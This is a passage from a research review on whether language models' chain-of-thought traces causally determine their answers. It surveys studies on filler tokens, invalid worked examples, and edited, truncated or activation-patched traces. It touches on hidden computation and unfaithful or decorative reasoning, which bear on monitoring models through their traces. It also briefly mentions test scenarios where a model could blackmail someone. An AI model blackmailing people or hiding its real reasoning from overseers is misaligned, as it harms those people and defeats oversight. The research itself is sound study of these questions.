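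Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a model can learn to use dots in place of written reasoning steps. They trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters on 3SUM, where the task is to decide whether any three strings of digits in a list add up to zero modulo 10 in every position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because their first digits (7 + 2 + 1) and their second digits (5 + 2 + 3) both add up to 10. One method is to add up every pair of strings and look for a third that brings the total to zero. A model can use each dot to process one pair.

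On lists of twelve, the model with dots scored 100%. Without them it scored 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. On lists of six it needed no dots. In a second task, counting matching pairs in disguised input, the model scored 93.6% with filler, 78.7% without it and 95.1% with a written trace. To test whether the dots contributed to the computation, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained 3SUM model and retrained only its last attention layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose as they allowed more dots, reaching 98% with 60% of the original number.

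The model needed specific training to use the dots. Half of the training samples wrote out the pair sums, and the other half had dots in their place. A model trained only on dots stayed at about 71%, no better than without them. When the written samples instead showed a search whose later steps depended on earlier ones, the skill failed to carry over to dots in eight of nine runs. Most human worked solutions also have steps that depend on earlier ones, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots.

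In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) inserted a meaningless pause token into ordinary web text during initial training, one for every ten positions, and did not train the model to predict it. Later they put 10 or 50 pauses before each answer. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the same model trained without pauses on eight of nine tasks. The gain was 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and 8 on CommonsenseQA, but accuracy on GSM8K only rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Introducing the pauses only in fine-tuning produced fewer and smaller gains, and accuracy on GSM8K fell.

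Written traces show nearly the opposite pattern. They help greatly on GSM8K and can lower accuracy on CommonsenseQA. The comparison is rough, because a model that solves only one word problem in thirteen has little skill for extra computation to improve. Still, the contrast suggests that pauses and written steps help in different ways.

### Filler in large models

By late 2025 the negative result no longer held. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) required models to answer mathematics questions immediately. In one condition he put a count such as "1 2 3 …" after the question, and in another he repeated the question several times. He used 907 mostly easy competition problems and a set of generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations each.

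Claude Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems rose from 45.2% to 51.0% when the filler was a count to 300. It scored 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum. The effect varied widely among other models. The table gives the change in percentage points, with an asterisk where the difference could easily be chance (p above 0.05).

| Model | Competition, filler | Competition, question repeated | Arithmetic, filler | Arithmetic, question repeated |
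|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +5.8 | +6.0 | +11.9 | +13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +6.7 | +7.5 | +13.6 | +17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +7.2 | +6.6 | −21.4 | +15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.1 | +4.0 | +1.2* | +8.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.5* | −0.6* | −1.5* | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o | −0.8* | −0.1* | −0.8* | −0.7* |
| DeepSeek V3 | +2.2 | +1.6* | +1.3* | +0.5* |
| Qwen3 235B | +1.1* | +4.2 | −1.2* | −0.7* |

The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude Opus 3, from 2024, so the ability existed for some time before anyone noticed it. Repeating the question helps more reliably than adding filler, but the repeats are not really filler. A model processes text from left to right, so it processes the opening of the first copy before it reaches what the question asks for. A second copy lets it process the opening again with the whole question already in context.

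These gains came from the extra tokens, and it hardly mattered what the prompt called them. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 after a reader suggested an explanation similar to the register account, that promising "extra space to process the problem" might merely signal that a correct answer is expected. With the promise but no filler, accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as the baseline. With filler and no promise it was 50.4%, and when the prompt called the filler numbers "distractor tokens" it was 51.1%.

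With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same competition problems, 45.4 points more than with neither reasoning nor filler. Filler recovers 5.8 of those points, about an eighth. More filler doesn't close the gap, as counting to 3,000 gave only 50.2%. For this model and these problems, extra computation without content explains a real but small part of the gain. Greenblatt leaves open whether filler helps with anything except the arithmetic inside the problems.

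Filler can help more on problems that suit it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested open-weight models on short tasks that break down into clear parts. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72%, but the gain was only three points when the model had to recall two facts and add them. DeepSeek V3 also gained almost nothing in Greenblatt's tests, so whether a model benefits from filler depends on the task. Brauer and colleagues also cite an earlier result of Greenblatt's, in which counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

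Filler placed before the question gave no gain. A discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that a token can draw only on the text before it, so the model can't use filler at the start of a prompt to process the question. Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled numbers or letters did roughly ten points worse on the questions with one fact. If filler helped only by allowing extra computation, the scrambled sequences should have done as well, since they offer just as many positions.

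Brauer and colleagues then found the intermediate values in the hidden states above the dots. They also replaced the states at the dots with those from another system of equations that had the same arithmetic but a different middle value. This changed the answer in 35% of cases, though the model gave the other system's answer in only 6%. Early quantities appeared in early layers and later ones in later layers, as they do when the model answers immediately, but they were spread across more positions. In a written trace, by contrast, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it down.

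We would expect that layout if filler adds width without depth, as the theory requires. Because dots add no serial steps, filler results support only the weaker claim that parallel work helps. Wang, who defends the latent account, nevertheless lists them as the most direct support for the rival view that "generic serial compute" drives the gains. Wang is right that such comparisons leave the rest of the gain unexplained, and asks for experiments that hold the amount of computation fixed and change only what the trace means.

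### Worked examples with bad reasoning

The other line of work lets the model write its own reasoning but changes the examples in the prompt. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the eight solved examples in a standard GSM8K prompt to make their reasoning invalid. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 and also gets 39.

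They also made a version with the steps in scrambled order, and another with reasoning from a different problem, so a calculation about the length of Patricia's hair followed the question about chocolates. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. The first two models are from OpenAI and the others are from Google.

| Model | No reasoning in the examples | Valid | Invalid | Scrambled | Irrelevant |
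|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 23.1 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 31.0 | 16.2 |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

The paper's headline result is that models keep over 80–90% of their performance when the examples contain invalid reasoning. That is a share of the total score, which includes what the model would score with no reasoning at all. As a share of the gain from reasoning, the figure is lower but still large: 73% for text-davinci-002, 76% for PaLM and 92% for text-davinci-003. The order and relevance of the steps mattered more than their validity, and without relevance the gain disappeared in three of the four models. None of the changes made much difference to Flan-PaLM, which Google had already trained on worked solutions to such tasks.

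The eight invalid examples are wrong only in their choice of what to add, subtract or multiply. Every equation is correct as arithmetic, and seven of the eight examples end in the right answer. The examples still show a model that it should take numbers from the question, combine them accurately one step at a time, and then state a result.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, divided the examples more finely, into symbols (numbers, names), patterns (equations, or the fixed form of an argument) and the remaining text. They used a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters. Besides GSM8K, they used a task that involves judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line." The reasoning in the examples for this task identifies the sport the person plays, then the sport the activity belongs to.

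| Worked examples | GSM8K, % | Sport, % |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 10.1 | 71.1 |
| Unaltered reasoning | 27.4 | 93.7 |
| Numbers or activities replaced by placeholders | 25.7 | 92.1 |
| False patterns, such as 5 + 3 = 7 or the wrong sport | 24.4 | 46.0 |
| Patterns removed | 21.5 | 79.0 |
| Patterns only | 10.0 | 74.1 |
| People and things that don't match the question | 16.6 | 69.2 |
| Reasoning in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* | 23.2 | 68.3 |

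Putting wrong sums in the examples did little harm on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues had not tested this, because they kept the arithmetic in their examples correct. Naming wrong sports in the examples for the sports task pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The answer in that task depends on whether the athlete's sport matches the action's, so an example that gets one of them wrong teaches the wrong rule.

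Equations alone did not help on GSM8K. One problem asked how far a crocodile grows in 13 years if it grows 8 inches in 4 years. With only equations, the model wrote 8 × 13 = 104. With sentences around the equations, it first worked out that the crocodile grows 2 inches a year, then got 26. Another problem asked for the number of legs on 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds. With only equations, the model added up the animals, but with sentences it first stated how many legs each kind has. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the patterns "trick" the model into writing sentences that resemble correct answers, but their examples suggest a more ordinary explanation, that the sentences supplied facts and units the calculation needed.

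The Yoda version comes closest to a test of register, since it keeps the information and changes the style. It lowered the GSM8K score by four points and eliminated the entire gain on the sports task. But for a model that writes from left to right, changing the word order also changes what it has to work out first. "Bryce Harper is a baseball player" lets the model write the name and then recall the sport, while "A baseball player Bryce Harper is" requires the sport first.

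The early studies covered too few tasks to support a general claim, and critics had also called those tasks too easy. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) therefore wrote invalid examples for all 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection on which earlier models had fallen short of the average human. One example simplified a logical expression on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. Averaged over the tasks, OpenAI's Codex did nearly as well with invalid examples as with valid ones, and better than with examples that gave only answers. The researchers had the budget to test only one model. They also found mistakes in at least three of the published "valid" prompts, including one that gave −61 times −3 as 123.

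### What the model writes after a bad example

These results concern the reasoning in the prompt, so they don't prove that valid reasoning doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues also read what the models went on to write, and the traces after invalid examples looked just like those after valid ones. In almost every case where the answer was right, the model had ignored the faulty logic in the prompt and reached the answer through sound steps.

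So the surviving gain is consistent with the content account. After eight invalid examples, the model may still write 3 × 12 = 36 for the pen problem and then use the 36. In the formula, P(r | X, q) would still favour good traces despite the bad examples, and the experiments don't manipulate the second factor, the dependence of the answer on the trace. The studies do support a register effect one stage earlier, when the model writes the trace. Examples that look like worked solutions are enough to make it write one of its own, whether or not their logic is valid.

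We learn more about the trace itself from the irrelevant examples, because their fault did carry over into the model's own reasoning. Wang and colleagues examined 20 traces from text-davinci-002 and found that 15 discussed some other problem, often about cats and dogs or passengers and buses. These traces still looked like school solutions, but accuracy fell to 11.0%, below the score with no reasoning. If the style alone produced correct answers, it should have produced some here. Instead, the model seems to have followed its trace and answered the wrong problem.

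### Worked examples and newer models

Invalid examples affect later models even less. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused Wang and colleagues' invalid examples and found that the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on GSM8K barely changed, at 79.2% and 89.5%. This may mean very little, because *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that adding solved examples, even good ones, mostly failed to improve on a simple instruction to reason step by step. It tested open models, including the Qwen2.5 series up to 72 billion parameters. In the 72-billion-parameter model, replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" made almost no difference. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still gained from examples.

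Part of the apparent benefit of examples came from how answers were scored. Common scoring programs took the last number in the output as the answer, but models without examples tended to put their answer in a box and keep writing. The examples showed models the expected layout. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, the advantage disappeared. Giving invalid examples to a model that ignores its examples tests nothing, and this probably applies to today's reasoning models too.

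Invalid examples can still lower accuracy when a prompt contains many of them. Yang and colleagues swapped the operators in GSM8K examples, plus for minus and times for divide, and kept the final answers correct. With four or five such examples, smaller open models did about as well as with sound ones, as in the earlier studies. With 40, accuracy halved on GSM8K and on a task about dates, but held steady on a coin-flipping task with only two possible answers. Yang and colleagues also put sound examples from an unrelated task, such as the one about sport, before GSM8K questions. The models still did mathematics, and some of these prompts worked nearly as well as mathematical ones. This is compatible with the failure of Wang and colleagues' irrelevant examples, because the reasoning in each sport example is at least relevant to that example's own question.

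The 40 false examples looked as much like worked solutions as 40 true ones would, so that resemblance wasn't enough to preserve the gain. The drop may have occurred because the models began to copy the false steps and follow them to false answers, or because the contradictions made the models erratic. Yang and colleagues found that the models' confidence fluctuated more from token to token after false examples, which fits either explanation.

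## Altering and deleting steps in a model's own trace

A model can write a sound trace after reading bad examples, so corrupting the examples in the prompt doesn't show whether the answer depends on the trace. To test that, researchers let the model write a trace, alter or delete part of it, put the edited trace back after the question, and compare the new answer with the old one. In the pen problem, they would change 36 to 35 and check whether the answer changes from 29 to 28.

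After editing a trace, experimenters may ask the model for an answer immediately, let it continue writing from the edit, or keep the rest of the original trace. A model that continues writing can fix the altered or missing step, and one that still has the later steps may find the correct value in them.

### Truncation, mistakes and paraphrase

Tamera Lanham of Anthropic and colleagues reported the best-known early tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 traces per question, most of them three to six sentences long. They cut off each trace after its first sentence, then its second, and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science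 questions.

Another model inserted a mistake by rewriting one sentence of the trace, and the first model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The second model changed 24% to 20%, and the first model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Because 6% was not among the answer choices, it picked 4.67%. The two tests ranked the eight tasks in almost the same order.

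How much a trace influenced the answer had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. Answers on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, were the second most sensitive to both kinds of edit, but traces raised accuracy there by only one percentage point. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a text, traces lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet they influenced answers more than on several tasks where they raised accuracy.

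Lanham and colleagues also used a model that couldn't see the question to reword the opening of each trace. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, so the gain doesn't come from information hidden in the exact wording. The result has less bearing on the register account, because the reworded versions were still orderly explanations. In a footnote, the paper mentions a similar hypothesis, that the style of a trace leads the model to imitate a more careful writer. The paper doesn't test this idea but cites Wei and colleagues' evidence against it.

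In the finding that drew most attention, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the model with 175 billion did on seven of the eight tasks. Answers to sums also changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models write less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. But they measured how often the trace changes the answer, and a trace can be accurate without changing it. The result is better evidence that models depend on written steps when they can't solve a problem without them.

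### Seven kinds of error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a much larger version of the mistakes test. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with nine billion parameters, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, cut everything after it, and had the model continue from there within the same response.

Two of their seven kinds of error, changing a number and swapping an operator, are arithmetical. The other five are verbal: asserting a wrong answer with confidence, ruling out the right one, reversing a conclusion, adding a misleading analogy, and denying a fact. They placed the errors a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace. They obtained 21,238 continuations from 7,691 correct traces and sorted the continuations by outcome. In a bypass, the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the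 error. In self-correction, it points out the error and then reaches the right answer. In error propagation, it ends with a wrong answer.

| Questions | Accuracy before any edit, % | Bypass, % | Self-correction, % | Error propagation, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

Errors carried through more often on the harder questions. But Jia and Mu used arithmetical errors only on GSM8K and verbal ones only on the other two datasets, so the table can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of error type. They added the missing combinations, using a BIG-Bench Hard task called multistep arithmetic as the hard counterpart to GSM8K. The figures are percentages of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

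| Type of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetical | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| Verbal | 6.5 | 18.6 |

The harder task produced far more wrong answers even when the type of error was held constant. A regression on 28,584 continuations attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to type of error. Those shares understate the importance of the type of error, which made a difference of 46 percentage points on multistep arithmetic, because that task supplied only about one continuation in twenty. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which involve logical expressions and counting objects, arithmetical errors did slightly less damage than verbal ones. Jia and Mu explain that a wrong number matters when the task needs that number and is otherwise noise. We would expect this if the content account were correct.

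MMLU provides the cleanest evidence on the effect of difficulty, because all its questions have the same format and were given the same five kinds of error. Across 29 subjects, propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The size of a numerical error hardly mattered, since adding one to a number did about as much harm as doubling it and adding three.

Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, followed errors more often, at rates of 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed them much less often (5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%), and its rates didn't rise steadily with difficulty. Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning with teaching it to check its work. If so, the small model learned this indirectly, by training on R1's traces.

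The division between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable than the error rate. Jia and Mu had another language model, Claude Haiku, judge whether continuations that ended correctly had mentioned the error. Across four wordings of the judge's instructions, the share it counted as bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people then labelled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4% of them. They classed many of the supposed self-corrections as bypasses.

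The human labels also lowered the error rates. The annotators checked a small set of BIG-Bench Hard continuations that the scoring program had marked wrong, and found that 40% had reached the right answer in a form the program didn't recognise. In a random sample, they put error propagation at 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BIG-Bench Hard. The original labels for the same BIG-Bench Hard sample gave 44%. The three datasets stay in the same order, but the gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard is probably smaller than the first table suggests. Probes on Gemma's activations also predicted better than chance which errors would propagate.

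### Recomputing the answer

Jia and Mu call a trace decorative if the model recovers the right answer after an error, because they reason that the trace did not determine that answer. They had the model continue its response rather than asking for the answer in a new turn, which would let it work the problem out again from the question.

But a model that continues its response can do the same thing, because the question and every step before the error are still in its context. After "3 × 12 = 35", it can multiply again and write "36 − 7 = 29", or copy 36 from an earlier line. Neither bypass would show that the model didn't use "36" in the original trace. The new text is also written working, so a model may bypass an error by relying on unaltered parts of the trace. The 94.5% bypass rate on GSM8K is therefore compatible with heavy reliance on the original steps.

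The effect of an error's position fits this explanation. Errors carried through in 33.5% of cases when they came a quarter of the way into the trace and in 22.5% when they came three quarters of the way in. A late error has more correct steps before it, which the model can use to recover. It also has fewer steps after it to affect, and Jia and Mu found that this explains part of the difference.

Error propagation is stronger evidence than a bypass. If an altered number reaches the answer, the model must have used it, and it presumably uses the correct number when the trace is unaltered. Jia and Mu checked that these wrong answers were not coincidences. Continuations that reached a wrong answer repeated more of the words unique to the inserted error than continuations that bypassed it did.

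An obvious precaution is to measure how well the model does with the question alone. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that without this control, we can't interpret a model's resistance to errors in the trace, because the model may not have needed the trace. He also found that edits can make a trace look more important than it is. Standard solutions to GSM8K problems end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the final third of these solutions, the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by 76 percentage points, but it fell by only 4 when he removed the answer line first.

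He then kept all the correct steps and changed only the answer line, to a wrong answer. Models with seven billion parameters almost never gave the right answer, whereas one with 32 billion gave the wrong answer from that line about 1% of the time. A test on a small model may therefore measure little more than whether it copies the last line. However, the solutions came with the benchmark and were not the models' own traces.

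### Deleting one sentence at a time

Deleting steps avoids showing the model false statements. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models, including commercial ones, on up to six tasks. They removed each sentence of a trace in turn and asked the model to answer the question given the remaining sentences. They define necessity as the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer, and sufficiency as the share that led to the right answer when the model saw only the question and that sentence. The table gives percentages for some of the models on GSM8K and on SST-2, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

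| Model | Necessity, SST-2 | Sufficiency, SST-2 | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning genuine when the trace raises accuracy and single sentences matter, as with o4-mini. They call it scaffolding when the trace helps but no single sentence matters, and decoration when neither is true. They conclude that most frontier models write decorative reasoning and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks accounts for the exceptions.

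The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. A review has only two possible labels, so a model that guessed without reading the text would match the right one about half the time. A rate of 1.6% suggests that the scoring program often failed to find an answer in the output. If so, it would have counted nearly every deletion as a change. Basu and Chakraborty had already found this kind of fault in a task of sorting news by topic, where correcting the program cut Claude's necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Kimi's results raise the same suspicion. Its accuracy on reviews without a trace was 3%, far worse than guessing, though Basu and Chakraborty take this as a sign that the model can't function without written steps.

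High sufficiency doesn't mean much either, because the model receives the question along with the single sentence. GPT-5.4 can identify "very, very slow" as a complaint whichever sentence of its trace it receives.

A deeper problem with deleting one step at a time is that a trace may repeat the same information. If it contains "3 × 12 = 36", "so there are 36 pens" and "36 − 7 = 29", the model can get 36 from any of the three lines. Deleting one changes nothing, even if the answer depends on having at least one of them. Basu and Chakraborty anticipate this objection and argue that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, removing a step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity can't exceed 1/k. They say a necessity of 0.1% for GPT-5.4 on reviews would imply at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd. But their inequality gives k ≤ 1,000, which makes 1,000 the maximum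 number of routes, not the minimum. Two complete routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because the model can use either one when the other is disrupted. If the model can answer directly from the question, that counts as one of the routes.

A low necessity score therefore doesn't show whether the model ignores a step or has a backup for it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also found that removing a single step, or replacing it with "Let me think...", rarely changed the answer, and attributes this to redundancy in the trace. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) notes that deletion is a stricter test than truncation, since deletion identifies steps the model can't do without, while truncation finds an opening stretch that is enough. A trace that solves the problem twice may have no indispensable steps, even though the model would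 fail to reach the answer if the trace were cut short before the first solution.

### Taking away a step's backup

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to measure steps that have a backup. They alter the numbers in a step by small random amounts, make the model answer immediately afterwards, and record how far the probability of its original final answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too. Their True-Thinking Score is the average of the two changes, ignoring sign:

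TTS = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose a line near the end of a trace repeats an earlier result. Altering the line might lower the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.94 if the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.10 if they are altered too. The score would be the average of the two drops, ½ (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255, so the line would count as useful, though a test with the earlier steps intact would have found almost no effect.

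Even by this more generous measure, many steps had almost no effect. On the MATH competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. For a distilled seven-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some were "aha" self-checks. In those cases, the check was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer when the numbers before the check were wrong.

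Low scores could still reflect backups that the alterations missed. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by deleting many steps together. Nemotron3-Super kept most of its accuracy after losing the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. Removing half a trace also removes many of the backups, so this is better evidence of dispensable steps than any number of single deletions. They then fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened traces. It kept its 88% accuracy on MATH while its average trace shrank from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third. (The paper's abstract gives 66%, which is roughly the share that remained.)

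Whether a model uses a step depends partly on its internal state. Zhao and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to the activations at altered steps that the distilled model had ignored. On one set of competition problems, this made the model abandon its correct answer in 55% of cases, compared with 4% when they added a random direction instead. The text of the steps did not change, so a model may be able to use a step even when it ignores it.

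Many idle steps come after the model has found its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that the answer often settles in a single step, well before the trace ends, and that later steps leave its probability unchanged. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that corrupting steps after that point had almost no effect, except on PrOntoQA, a logic test whose steps depend tightly on each other, where it lowered accuracy by about nine points. Idle steps at the end of a trace don't show whether the earlier steps mattered.

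Zhao and colleagues report, however, that later steps tend to score higher than earlier ones. This may be because they make the model answer right after each step. An early step that chooses a good approach can't raise the probability of the answer until the model has carried that approach out.

### Letting the model write a different sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided both forced answers and outside edits. At each sentence of a trace, they had the model start again from just before it and write the rest 100 times. They kept the runs in which the new sentence meant something different and compared their final answers with those from runs that included the original sentence. The importance of sentence S is

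D_KL[ p(A′ | T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(A) ]

where T is the replacement sentence, A′ and A are the final answers without and with S, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

"Thought Anchors" studied a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each, averaging 144 sentences. Calculations appeared to matter most when the model had to answer immediately after each sentence, but when it could continue writing, the most important sentences were those that made a plan or expressed doubt and backtracked.

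One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, but in sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal, which led it to 419,430 and the correct answer. Expected accuracy rose sharply at that sentence, but the accuracy of forced answers did not, because the model had not yet done the conversion it needed to answer correctly.

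Calculations score low on this measure partly because the model would have made them anyway. Once the plan is to convert to decimal, the model will probably calculate 419,430 even if a run starts with a different sentence. Both versions then contain the number, so comparing them can't show what would happen without it. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully account for sentences that the model could reach in several ways.

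Their result broadens the content account to include steps that matter because they select a method, such as the decision to convert to decimal, even though they store no intermediate result. The style of that sentence doesn't explain its effect, because "let's count four bits per digit" is just as typical of an explanation and leads to the wrong answer.

In *Thought Branches*, several of the same researchers (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model responds to text it didn't write. They used scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing, and inserted sentences into its trace that might deter it, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other traces changed the outcome very little on average. The handwritten ones often looked out of place, and the model ignored or quickly overrode them. The researchers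 then had the model generate many possible sentences at the same point and picked ones with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing.

This weakens any conclusion from an ignored edit. The model may ignore an inserted sentence because it doesn't fit the surrounding text, yet rely on its own sentences in the same position. Jia and Mu acknowledge that no model would write some of their errors on its own, such as an abrupt assertion that the answer is clearly the Golgi apparatus. They defend the method because models do encounter foreign text in practice, for example in search results or the output of other programs. Their error rates may be a poor guide to how a model uses undisturbed reasoning, even if they describe those cases well.

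Macar and colleagues also found that when they removed a sentence and let the model continue, it often expressed the same idea a few lines later. They therefore regenerated the text until the idea no longer reappeared, and only then measured the effect of removing it. Sentences that set out a plan were hard to eliminate and had large effects once they were gone. On the simpler measure, which allowed the idea to return, all kinds of sentence had looked about equally important.

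### Hiding and replacing what the model reads

Researchers with access to a model's internals can leave the text unchanged and alter what information later positions take from it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, blocked attention to chosen sentences in traces for addition problems. A typical trace works out a carry in one sentence and adds it to the next column in another. Blocking only the sentence that adds the carry caused no more disruption than blocking a random sentence. Blocking it together with the sentence before it changed the digit in that column significantly more often than blocking a random pair. Testing only one sentence at a time would therefore have made the written carry seem unimportant. Blocking the pair also disturbed other digits, though, so the missing carry may not explain the whole effect.

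Dalton used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct because its developers published a copy, or checkpoint, after each stage of its later training: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He had each checkpoint read traces written by all three and then give an answer. The three did about equally well with traces from the same source, and all did best with traces from the final checkpoint. The last stage of training thus seems to have improved the model's traces more than its ability to use them. If an earlier checkpoint can benefit from a later one's trace, the benefit must come from the text. Dalton can't tell whether the checkpoints calculate from the trace, check their work against it or copy an answer from it.

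Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared editing the text with editing the activations. Their problems are chains of two to six lookups among invented names, with all the facts in the prompt, so the model can't recall an answer from training. For each step, they prepared a version of the problem in which that step leads to a different name, and they knew in advance which final answer should follow. They then copied the activations for the different name into the original run, at the position where the model had written the step, a technique called activation patching. They counted a change only if the model switched to the answer they had predicted, which rules out random disruption.

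In Qwen3-4B, patching the written step produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for patching a random position. Patching the underlying fact in the prompt succeeded in 83% of cases, so the written step had nearly as much influence as that fact. Editing the name in the text succeeded in 88.2%. The gap between text editing and patching was 20 points on chains of two lookups and 7 points on chains of six. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, patching succeeded in 68.4% of cases with two lookups but only 29.7% with six.

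Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its steps. Another explanation is that patching is a weaker intervention. Editing the text changes the activations at every layer, whereas their main patch replaced them at layer 8, so later positions could still read the original name in the layers below.

Both methods found far more reliance on written steps than Jia and Mu found on GSM8K, although Qwen3-4B is less than half the size of Gemma. Qwen3-4B's rate under patching stayed between 75% and 79% as chains got longer. The kind of edit probably matters. A model can detect an error like 3 × 12 = 35 from the line itself, but it can catch a wrong invented name only by repeating the lookup. If models follow errors that are hard to detect and correct the easy ones, Gemma's high bypass rate on GSM8K may reflect how easily it detects bad arithmetic more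 than how little it uses its steps.

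## Changing the register of the trace

The worked solution to the pen problem and its casual version come close to an ideal test of the register account. In the ideal test, two traces give the same steps in the same order and at the same length, and differ only in register. If T is the textbook version and C the casual one, the effect of register on a question Q is

P(correct | Q, T) − P(correct | Q, C)

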